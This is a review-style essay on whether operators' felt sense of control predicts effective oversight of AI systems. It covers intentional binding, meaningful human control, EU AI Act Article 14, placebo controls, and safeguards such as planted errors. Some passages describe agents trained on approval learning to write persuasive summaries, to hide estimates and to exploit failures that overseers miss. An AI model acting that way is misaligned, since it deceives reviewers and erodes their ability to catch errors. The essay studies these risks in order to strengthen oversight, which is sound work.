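Researchers recommended designing for felt agency before anyone had shown that it predicts error detection. Some want to use agency scores to compare interfaces, and others want to raise felt agency so that operators accept automated systems. One master's thesis cites research on felt agency as support for a theory of what it takes to control an autonomous machine.

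### Agency scores as a test of interfaces

In their 2012 review, Berberian and colleagues called intentional binding a new tool for evaluating interfaces between people and machines. They expected it to lead to a method for testing how well an interface supports felt agency. They expected that method to also show how well the interface keeps the operator in the loop, but the link between felt agency and staying in the loop is untested.

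Berberian and colleagues also suggested how designers might raise an operator's feeling of control. They proposed to "artificially modulate" it using principles from the psychologist Daniel Wegner, who held that people feel they caused an event if they thought of it just beforehand, the thought fits the event, and nothing else seems a likely cause.

However, the principles also increase felt agency over events a person had no part in. In an experiment that Berberian and colleagues describe, participants typed random letters for five minutes without seeing the screen, then rated how far they had authored words that a program had supposedly found in their typing. They had typed none of the words, but they gave higher ratings to "deer", which they had seen in an earlier task. Similarly, an interface might raise a pilot's agency score by mentioning a left turn just before the autopilot makes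 one, even if the pilot could not have prevented it.

Some designers have since switched from measuring binding to asking users for ratings. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of household robots, mentions doubts about whether implicit measures predict outcomes for users, and uses a six-item questionnaire instead. A questionnaire avoids the dispute over what binding measures, but designers still need evidence linking its scores to error detection.

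### Explanations, agency and acceptance

Pagliari and colleagues propose that explaining an AI system's decisions increases operators' felt agency, which in turn makes the system more acceptable to them. Acceptance matters in practice because a driving aid can't protect anyone if drivers switch it off.

Pagliari and colleagues recommend that a system display its intentions, which they divide into three levels. A distal intention is the overall aim, a proximal intention is what the system is about to do in the present situation, and a motor intention is the detailed movement. A drone might report that it is searching a valley for a missing walker (distal), about to turn left around a ridge (proximal), or banking by 20 degrees (motor). They recommend that the system also display its confidence that the action will achieve its aim. They present these ideas as suggestions and call for experiments,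 particularly on the distal level.

Such displays don't always raise felt agency. Le Goff and colleagues' messages to aircraft supervisors did, but in the preliminary robot experiment by Berberian and colleagues, showing people the robot's intended speed and direction did not change how much control they felt.

Acceptance is also a doubtful goal for oversight, because operators can accept wrong decisions. Pagliari and colleagues warn that the line between explanation and manipulation can be thin, and say that explanations should not lead operators to accept a system's proposals without discussion. They also suggest showing the options that the system rejected, which could give operators grounds to challenge its choice. But the outcomes they want future experiments to measure are felt control, acceptance and confidence. Without a count of the wrong decisions that operators accept, researchers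 could not tell a good explanation from one that is only persuasive.

*Verification Without Distrust* makes the more cautious proposal of tracking perceived control alongside satisfaction in chatbots. Users were considerably more satisfied than they felt in control (d = 0.72), and neither their trust nor their oversight behaviour explained much of this gap. If checking and correcting answers has so little to do with feeling in control, a control score is unlikely to reveal who checks. The paper advises designers to work on making the effects of corrections predictable and lasting across sessions, which are aspects of actual control that designers can test directly.

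The word "agency" causes part of the confusion. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 161 papers on human-computer interaction. Eighty dealt only with what people could actually do, 46 only with what they experienced, and 33 with both. 58 papers explicitly defined agency or autonomy, and 57 left it unclear why either was valuable. Many claimed benefits without saying which kind of agency would produce them. A designer could easily read that agency improves results and measure the feeling of agency, when the claim was about actual influence.

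### Meaningful human control

The most ambitious proposal comes from a master's thesis, *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control* (Tiebosch, 2024). Meaningful human control is the principle that people should remain in control of autonomous systems, and morally responsible for them, even when they do not operate them directly. It is meant to prevent responsibility gaps, in which a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be blamed. Tiebosch uses a version by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, which has two conditions.

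The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. A self-driving car can meet this condition at a junction by following the passenger's route and safety preferences without anyone touching the wheel. The tracing condition requires that people can trace what the system does back to at least one human who understands the system and their own responsibility for it.

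Tiebosch illustrates the difference with Mark, who has no medical training and tells a diagnostic system to produce a diagnosis. In Tiebosch's view, the system satisfies tracking by doing so. But the tracing condition fails, because it would be unfair to hold Mark morally responsible if treatment based on a wrong diagnosis harmed the patient, since he did not understand how the system reached its answer.

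Human reasons can conflict, so later work on the theory ranks them by how closely they relate to a particular action. Wanting to lock a door is a proximal reason, and wanting to keep burglars out is a more distal one. A system might follow two rules:

1. Respond to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Among the reasons that remain, respond to the most proximal.

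Under these rules, a machine can ignore a command and still leave the person in meaningful control.

### The argument from felt agency

Tiebosch connects this theory to the shared-control experiments. In the dot task, the computer raised felt agency by discarding wrong turns, which is almost exactly what the two rules require. Automatic braking that did what drivers wanted did not reduce their felt agency. Tiebosch concludes that felt agency depends on how well a system's behaviour matches a person's intentions, especially their distal intentions, and not on whether the machine obeys every command.

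Tiebosch concludes from this that the experiments support the tracking condition as an account of control, and that measures such as intentional binding may help evaluate whether a system meets it. Tiebosch even suggests that the connection between felt agency and meaningful human control can ensure that designing for one also means designing for the other.

The experiments support a modest part of this. People can feel in control of a machine that overrides some of their commands, so machine autonomy and felt control can coexist. The inference from feeling in control to actual tracking is much weaker.

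Felt agency can depend only on a match with intentions that the person perceives or believes in. Tiebosch cites a virtual-reality experiment in which the display halved participants' visible movement errors. Participants felt more agency over the object they were moving, although the display misrepresented where their hands were. Tiebosch counts this as evidence that a match with intentions matters, but it also shows that a display can create the appearance of a match. A silent error creates the same appearance, so a reviewer may feel in control of an AI agent that fails the tracking condition.

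A real match may also be accidental. Tracking requires the system to respond to someone's reasons, so that it would have behaved differently if those reasons had been different. In Nakashima and Kumada's experiment, people gave higher ratings when the circle stopped on its target by chance, even though it was not responding to anyone's reasons.

The operator's feeling also doesn't cover everyone whose reasons count, since the theory includes designers and policymakers. Suppose a car keeps to the speed limit even though its driver is late. The driver may feel less in control, but the car is responding to a more distal reason, public safety, as the two rules require. A low agency score would wrongly suggest that tracking had failed.

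The autopilot experiment is harder for Tiebosch to explain. The automation worked toward the participants' own aim of avoiding another aircraft, yet their felt agency fell as it took over more of the work. Tiebosch replies that the automation removed people from the decision, and that letting them approve, reject or change its suggestions might have preserved their felt agency. This is plausible, but it means that felt agency depends on involvement as well as on a match with intentions.

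A driving study in which automated steering lowered felt agency presents a similar difficulty. Tiebosch suggests that experienced drivers had detailed intentions that the steering violated. He points to one participant without a licence who felt more agency with the automated steering, but one person is very little evidence. If researchers infer a mismatch between intentions and steering whenever felt agency falls, no result could count against the theory. To test it, they would need to record what drivers intended before the automation acted, then check whether departures from those intentions predicted the agency ratings.

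Tracing raises a different problem because it requires understanding. Tiebosch argues that people with a strong sense of agency tend to accept responsibility, while those with a weak one may disown what the system does. But people can be willing to take responsibility without being able to exercise it. Mark might feel fully in charge of the diagnosis and gladly sign it without knowing how the system reached it. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (2026) summarises another set of conditions for meaningful oversight, including that people's responsibilities should match their actual capacity for control. Raising Mark's felt agency without teaching him how the system works would make the mismatch between his responsibility and his control harder to see.

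### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act lists more concretely what overseers need. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the current text, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers must supply the system so that overseers can do five things, as appropriate and proportionate. The tests in the right-hand column are illustrations and not part of the law.

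| What Article 14 must enable overseers to do | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Plant faults, including silent ones, and see which ones overseers find |
| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output (automation bias) | Compare how often they reach a wrong answer with and without the system's advice |
| Interpret its output correctly | Ask which conclusions a given output supports |
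| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Check that overrides work and that overseers use them on wrong outputs |
| Intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state | Time an unannounced stop drill |

None of these clauses is about feeling in control. The clause on automation bias comes closest to describing a state of mind, but an overseer aware of that bias has reason to distrust the feeling that all is well. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, Article 14 also generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, regardless of how sure the first person feels.

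Felt agency could matter indirectly to the clauses on overriding and stopping a system. An overseer who believes that the stop button does nothing may never press it, so a provider has some reason to ask whether overseers know what they can do. The button must also work, or an overseer's confidence in it will be misplaced.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the awareness clause will be hard to enforce, and that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A company could easily prove that it had shown its staff a warning about over-reliance, but it would have more trouble proving that the warning changed which outputs they accepted.

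Article 14 is in force, but its requirements do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect six days before that date and postponed them without changing Article 14's wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Providers therefore have a year or more to find out whether overseers can do what the law describes.

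### Low felt agency as a reason to look closer

One modest use of felt agency is to treat a low score as a reason to look for problems, without taking a high score as evidence that there are none. If several reviewers say that they have little control over an AI agent, their manager can test whether the agent acts on their corrections. Asking them takes little effort, and the people who use a system every day may be the first to know that its override button does not work. This use assumes that they answer honestly and that someone has the resources to follow up false alarms.

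Felt agency is less useful for deciding which individual outputs to recheck. Suppose an overseer reviews 200 outputs, of which 10 contain obvious errors and 10 contain silent ones. The overseer reports low control after 8 of the obvious errors, 1 of the silent errors and 18 of the 180 correct outputs. Rechecking those 27 outputs would cover nine errors, but the overseer had probably already noticed the eight obvious ones. The other nine silent errors would not be rechecked.

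Asking reviewers about their sense of agency might help more than the resulting score does. Didion and colleagues recommend that designers encourage people to reflect on their actions and make a deliberate judgement about responsibility. A reviewer who has to say what they controlled may realise, for example, that they never read the section on refunds. This assumes that people still think about the question after seeing it fifty times.

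### Felt agency and the overseer's job

Felt agency may also help predict whether people will accept the role of overseer and stay in it. Someone can willingly take the role and still reject many of the system's decisions. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) observes that research has mostly focused on the results of oversight and neglected the people who do it, although other work links a lack of autonomy to harm. An employer who wants these jobs to be bearable has reason to ask how much control overseers feel they have, even if the answers don't predict anything about errors. This reasoning assumes that felt control affects whether people take or leave such jobs, which the employer could test using resignation records.

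*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects this concern with effectiveness by relating the requirement that overseers have causal power to the design aim that they identify with their role and see their contribution as meaningful. Both are worth having, but an overseer can find the work meaningful while management ignores every objection they raise. A job satisfaction survey should therefore come with a record of what happened to overseers' objections.

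### One score beside a detection test

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that evaluations of oversight measure error detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental load and recovery, and not just whether an approval button exists. It adds that an agent that asks for approval after an irreversible action is only notifying the person, who can no longer control it. Felt agency is not on the list, but an organisation could record it alongside these measures.

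| | Finds most planted errors | Misses many planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Feels in control** | No obvious problem on these two measures | Show the overseer the missed errors; check whether the interface gives false reassurance |
| **Feels little control** | Check authority, workload and whether the person wants to stay | Check the tools and authority first, then training |

The rating is most useful for deciding what to investigate after the detection test. Two overseers may miss the same number of errors, one because they stopped looking when nobody acted on their objections, and the other because they trust a row of green ticks. A control rating might help tell these cases apart, and they need different remedies. This assumes that the test includes realistic silent errors and enough correct outputs to expose needless objections, and that the ratings don't affect anyone's pay or promotion.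 An organisation that can use only one measure should choose the detection test, because two overseers with the same high rating could belong in either column of the table.

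## What can go wrong when interfaces are optimized for felt agency

Users' ratings of how in control they feel are much easier to collect than error-detection test results, so a team comparing many prototypes may rank them by the ratings alone. Even if the ratings correlate with error detection, picking the top-rated design may improve detection very little. It can also make detection worse if some designs make users feel more in control without giving them more control.

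### Picking the best of 20 designs

Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a tool for reviewing AI-written reports and asks each version's users how much control they felt. Across the designs, average felt agency correlates with error detection at 0.2. (The figure is invented, since no study seems to have measured it.) If both quantities follow a normal curve, the highest of 20 ratings lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's expected advantage in detection is then

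expected gain = correlation × lead in felt agency = 0.2 × 1.87 ≈ 0.37 standard deviations

If the team could measure detection directly and rank the designs by it, it would gain the full 1.87 standard deviations. Suppose reviewers catch 50% of errors with the average design, and detection rates across designs have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Reviewers would then catch about 52% of errors with the design ranked highest for felt agency, and about 59% with the one ranked highest for detection.

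The gain is small because the top-rated design usually wins for reasons that have little to do with detection, such as a quick response or a pleasant layout. It has about a 35% chance of being worse than the average design at helping people catch errors. Building more designs hardly helps, since the best-rated of 1,000 would have an expected gain of 0.65, less than the 0.85 the team would get by measuring detection in three designs and choosing the best.

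### How the correlation can turn negative

Suppose that ten of the 20 designs have a slider labelled "strictness" that does not affect the AI's work. The slider raises felt agency by two standard deviations. If it has no effect on detection, the correlation across all 20 designs falls from 0.2 to 0.14 but stays positive. The correlation can turn negative only if the designs with the slider are also worse for detection. This could happen because the slider reassures reviewers, as the reassurance account predicts, or because the team built it instead of a display of evidence.

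The next table assumes that detection is 0.8 standard deviations lower in the designs with the slider.

| | Ten designs without the slider | Ten designs with the slider |
|---|---|---|
| Average felt agency | 0 | 2 |
| Average detection | 0 | −0.8 |
| Correlation within the group | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Expected detection with the group's top-rated design | 0.31 | −0.49 |

Across all 20 designs the correlation is now about −0.13, although it is still 0.2 within each group. The top-rated design almost always has the slider, so if the team chooses it, they can expect reviewers to catch about 47.5% of errors, compared with 50% for the average design without the slider.

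A team that checked before anyone thought of the slider would have found a positive correlation between felt agency and error detection. But designers copy features from winning designs, so the slider would probably spread in the next round. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people target it. Selection also favours extreme scores, so if the relation between felt agency and detection is curved, the winner may be a design that makes people feel so in control that they see no need to check.

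How likely this is depends on how easily a designer can raise felt agency. In Nakashima and Kumada's experiments, a flash at the moment of a key press was enough to raise it slightly.

### Controls that do nothing

Researchers have tested controls much like the slider on social media. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with their feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed did not behave as expected, users often took responsibility, even if the control worked at random. A reviewer who did the same would be unlikely to report a broken override button.

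Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, repeated the test with 762 American adults, who browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, and others had an identical-looking slider that only shuffled them. Using the fake slider raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. The estimated effect of using the working slider was slightly smaller, but the study could not distinguish the two effects. This suggests that users' ratings of control would not have shown which slider worked.

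The effect on satisfaction was much smaller than the one Vaccaro and colleagues had found. They reported an increase of about 1 point on a 7-point scale, while the largest difference between any two groups in the new experiment was equivalent to 0.13 points. One possible reason is that the earlier feed displayed only ten posts at a time, so even a fake slider let people see new ones. The estimated effect on felt control is less certain than a comparison between randomly assigned groups would be, because people chose whether to use the slider, and only about 30% of those who had one did.

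In follow-up experiments, including one or more with regular Twitter users (123 in total), people who had a slider but left it alone also tended to feel more in control than people without one, though they were no more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues suggest that people who left the slider alone may have interpreted the question about control as whether they could act, while people who used it may have interpreted it as whether they had changed something. An unused "reject" button could similarly raise a reviewer's control rating.

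These experiments show that a fake control can raise the rating a little, but they didn't test whether it makes people careless, because participants had no errors to catch. People may recognize that such controls are fake when the results are easy to check. In *PILOT*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) had ten people compare three sets of controls for a social media feed. Their experience depended more on whether they could verify and repair the results than on how many controls they had. This is encouraging for designers who add real control, but silent errors are by definition hard to verify.

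### Algorithms that people can slightly adjust

A design can also give people real control, but too little to matter. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to predict how well American students had done on a maths test. Participants could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. In the first experiment, 32% chose the model when they could not change its predictions, and 76% chose it when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles.

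A later experiment varied how much participants could adjust the model's predictions. When they could change nothing, 47% chose to use the model, compared with 68% when they could move each prediction by 2 percentiles and 71% when they could move it by 5 or 10. Participants wanted some control but hardly cared how much. If felt agency follows the same pattern, a team could get most of the increase in felt agency from a control that barely affects the result.

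In the last experiment, people who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process, and their satisfaction depended less on results. When participants learned how far off their predictions had been, satisfaction fell among those who could not adjust the model, even though their predictions had been slightly more accurate than the other group's. It did not reliably fall among those who could adjust it. This is worrying for oversight, because overseers should reconsider when they learn of errors.

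Letting people adjust the model generally improved accuracy, but only because it persuaded them to use the model. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result for 280 people who predicted demand for rental bikes. When participants could adjust the model by up to 50 bikes, the share who chose it rose from 51% to 74%, and the whole group's average error fell from 128 bikes to 110. The model's own average error was about 80. Graphs of how the model worked had no reliable effect on whether people chose it or on their accuracy. A team that selected designs by how many people used the model would therefore keep the adjustment and might drop the graphs, even though the graphs gave people some means of judging the model's reasoning.

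Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, removed the benefit of persuasion by giving all 292 participants a recommendation as they predicted the same kind of test scores. The recommendation came from either an algorithm or another person, and the two were equally accurate. Some participants had to accept it, while others could adjust it.

| | Had to accept | Could adjust |
|---|---|---|
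| Chose the algorithm over the person | 66% | 73% |
| Confidence in the submitted predictions (0 to 100) | 41 | 48 |
| Average error (percentiles) | 17.4 | 18.0 |

Being able to adjust the recommendations made people more confident and their predictions slightly less accurate. They were less likely to change the recommendations that were furthest from the truth (60%) than the others (64%), and they made smaller corrections when they did, so their adjustments were not a reliable safeguard against the worst mistakes.

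Participants had little chance of improving the algorithm's forecasts, since they saw the same nine facts about each student as the algorithm and never learned the right answers. Dietvorst and colleagues mention supply-chain experts whose large adjustments improved forecasts, probably because they knew things the algorithm did not. The studies also measured confidence and satisfaction rather than felt agency. They still show that giving people control can make them happier with a system and more willing to use it without improving their ability to correct it. Some interfaces for checking AI work have similarly raised users' confidence without helping them catch more errors.

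*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), however, reports that people who gave a system feedback trusted it less and thought it less accurate, even when it improved afterwards. Asking people to correct a system may draw their attention to its mistakes, which would help them oversee it.

### Conversations that users rate favourably

Companies already use ratings from users to improve AI models, so there is some evidence of what those ratings reward. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving method to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for "situational disempowerment", which it defines as having inaccurate beliefs about reality, making value judgements untrue to one's own values, or acting against those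 values.

A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a conversation had this potential if Claude confirmed a user's belief that a conspiracy was following them, or wrote every message the user sent to a partner. The most common severe form was the potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software development. The researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because people may never return to say that they regret something.

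To find out what users thought of such conversations, the researchers examined more than 500,000 others that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had apparently come to believe something false. Conversations in which users had acted against their values got a lower share, probably because many of these users had already expressed regret. As with silent errors, people gave good ratings when they had not noticed the harm.

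A thumbs up rates a whole conversation, though, and doesn't directly measure how much control the user felt. Sharma and colleagues also distinguish disempowerment from reduced agency, since someone can act effectively on values that are not their own. A user who begs Claude to make every decision may feel very little control and still be grateful. In that case, a rating of felt agency might reveal a problem that the thumbs up missed.

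The study also directly tested the effect of selecting answers with a preference model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer. This one was also meant to favour honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts likely to produce disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the model to pick the best from samples of increasing size. Selecting from larger samples did not substantially change the share of disempowering answers. Optimizing for a proxy can therefore fail to reduce a problem without making it worse, but it should not be expected to remove a problem the proxy does not measure.

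### Smooth interaction and weaker checking

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe how selecting agents for user approval could weaken oversight over time. An alert overseer examines an agent's plan and sometimes rejects it, but a tired one approves whatever sounds fluent. If developers count both approvals as success and train the agent on them, it will learn to write confident summaries, oversimplify its plans and require less thought from the overseer. These changes make it easier to approve work without reading it, so the next round of approvals is even weaker evidence of quality. An agent might also learn which failures its users tend to miss.

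This cycle can occur without anyone intending it. According to Mitchell and colleagues, it can happen whenever approval diverges from "well-scrutinized correct action". They support each step with research on over-reliance and on how people respond to agreeable AI, but they do not demonstrate the whole cycle in a working product.

The argument is about approval, and training on felt agency could have different effects. An agent that never asked for a decision might win approval but leave users feeling uninvolved. To raise felt agency, it would have to involve them, and the easiest way would be to ask simple questions. It might let a reviewer choose a report's tone and title but never mention that it had estimated a missing price. The reviewer would have made real decisions, but none that could expose the error.

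### The cost of too little felt agency

Designers should still take felt agency into account. People who feel that nothing depends on them may stop paying attention, as some researchers suspect happens to supervisors of autopilots. They may also refuse to use a system that would have helped them. In Dietvorst and colleagues' first experiment, two thirds of participants rejected a model they couldn't change, and most would have earned more by accepting it. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists a desire for agency among the reasons people prefer human judgement to algorithms that perform better.

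Measures that improve checking can also be unpopular. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate friction, such as having reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's, or asking what evidence would change their mind. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) found that wrong advice from a supposed AI system affected people's verdicts on defendants, which is a good reason to want an independent answer. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems that reduce over-reliance.

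In *Am I in Control?*, Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026) redesigned the TikTok feed to support users' sense of agency and found a similar tension between what users liked and what was effective. Participants' favourite design split the feed into pages, but its effects were subtler than those of the alternatives. The researchers concluded that effective designs can feel intrusive.

Suppose that reviewers catch 50% of errors with a smooth interface, 70% when added friction makes them enter their own answer, and only 20% when they bypass that step by typing nonsense. If they bypass it in a quarter of reviews, they catch 57.5% of errors overall, so the friction still helps. If they bypass it in more than 40%, the smooth interface is better. A team that tested the friction only on cooperative volunteers would not discover this problem.

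However, friction doesn't necessarily reduce felt agency. A reviewer who writes down an answer before seeing the AI's may feel more strongly that the final verdict is their own. The team could therefore look for forms of friction that people accept and save the most demanding ones for decisions where a mistake would do serious harm.

### Safeguards

The team with 20 designs could protect itself in several ways, each of which has its own weakness.

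| Safeguard | What it can expose | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Plant known errors in the AI's work | Errors that reviewers miss, including silent ones | Reviewers learn to recognise the planted errors, or designers tune the interface to them |
| Report detection alongside felt agency | Designs that score well on only one of them | Managers combine the two, and a high rating makes up for poor detection |
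| Reject designs that raise only felt agency | The fake slider | A small test rejects a good design or passes a bad one |
| Move each control and compare the AI's output | Controls that do nothing | A control works but affects nothing important |
| Track review times and approval rates | Reviewers who approve ever faster | A fast reviewer may simply be skilled, and managers may use the records to judge staff |

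Planting errors is the most important of these safeguards, since the second and third depend on it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an organisation should also plant errors after release, and give overseers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. The planted errors should vary, and someone must remove them before the work goes to a client. The team should retest the winning design on errors that were not used to select it, because the highest of 20 scores is partly luck. The test also needs correct reports, to show when overseers object needlessly.

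Ranking designs by error detection takes far fewer judgements than establishing that any two of them differ. To show reliably that reviewers catch 55% of errors with one design and 50% with another, the team would need roughly 1,600 judgements of planted errors for each. With only 150 independent judgements per design, the detection scores would have a reliability of about 0.6, and the expected gain from picking the top-scoring design would be 1.45 standard deviations, almost four times the gain from ranking by felt agency.

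Combining the two scores would be risky. If the team added them, an average design with the fake slider would score 1.2 (2 for felt agency and −0.8 for detection) and beat a design that was half a standard deviation better than average on both. Using felt agency as a minimum requirement would be safer. In the original example, before the slider, the team could discard the ten designs with the lowest felt agency and choose among the rest by detection. The expected gain would be about 1.7, so the team would give up little detection to avoid designs that people might refuse to use. Once some designs have fake controls, the team should remove those designs first, because they would otherwise take most of the places in the top half for felt agency. It should then set the minimum at the level where people are willing to use the tool.

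Users can also help find misleading controls. Hsu and colleagues suggest that auditors ask people why they use a feature and how they think it works. If reviewers say that the "strictness" slider makes the AI check its sources twice, but it doesn't, the team has found a false belief that would have raised the design's rating for control.
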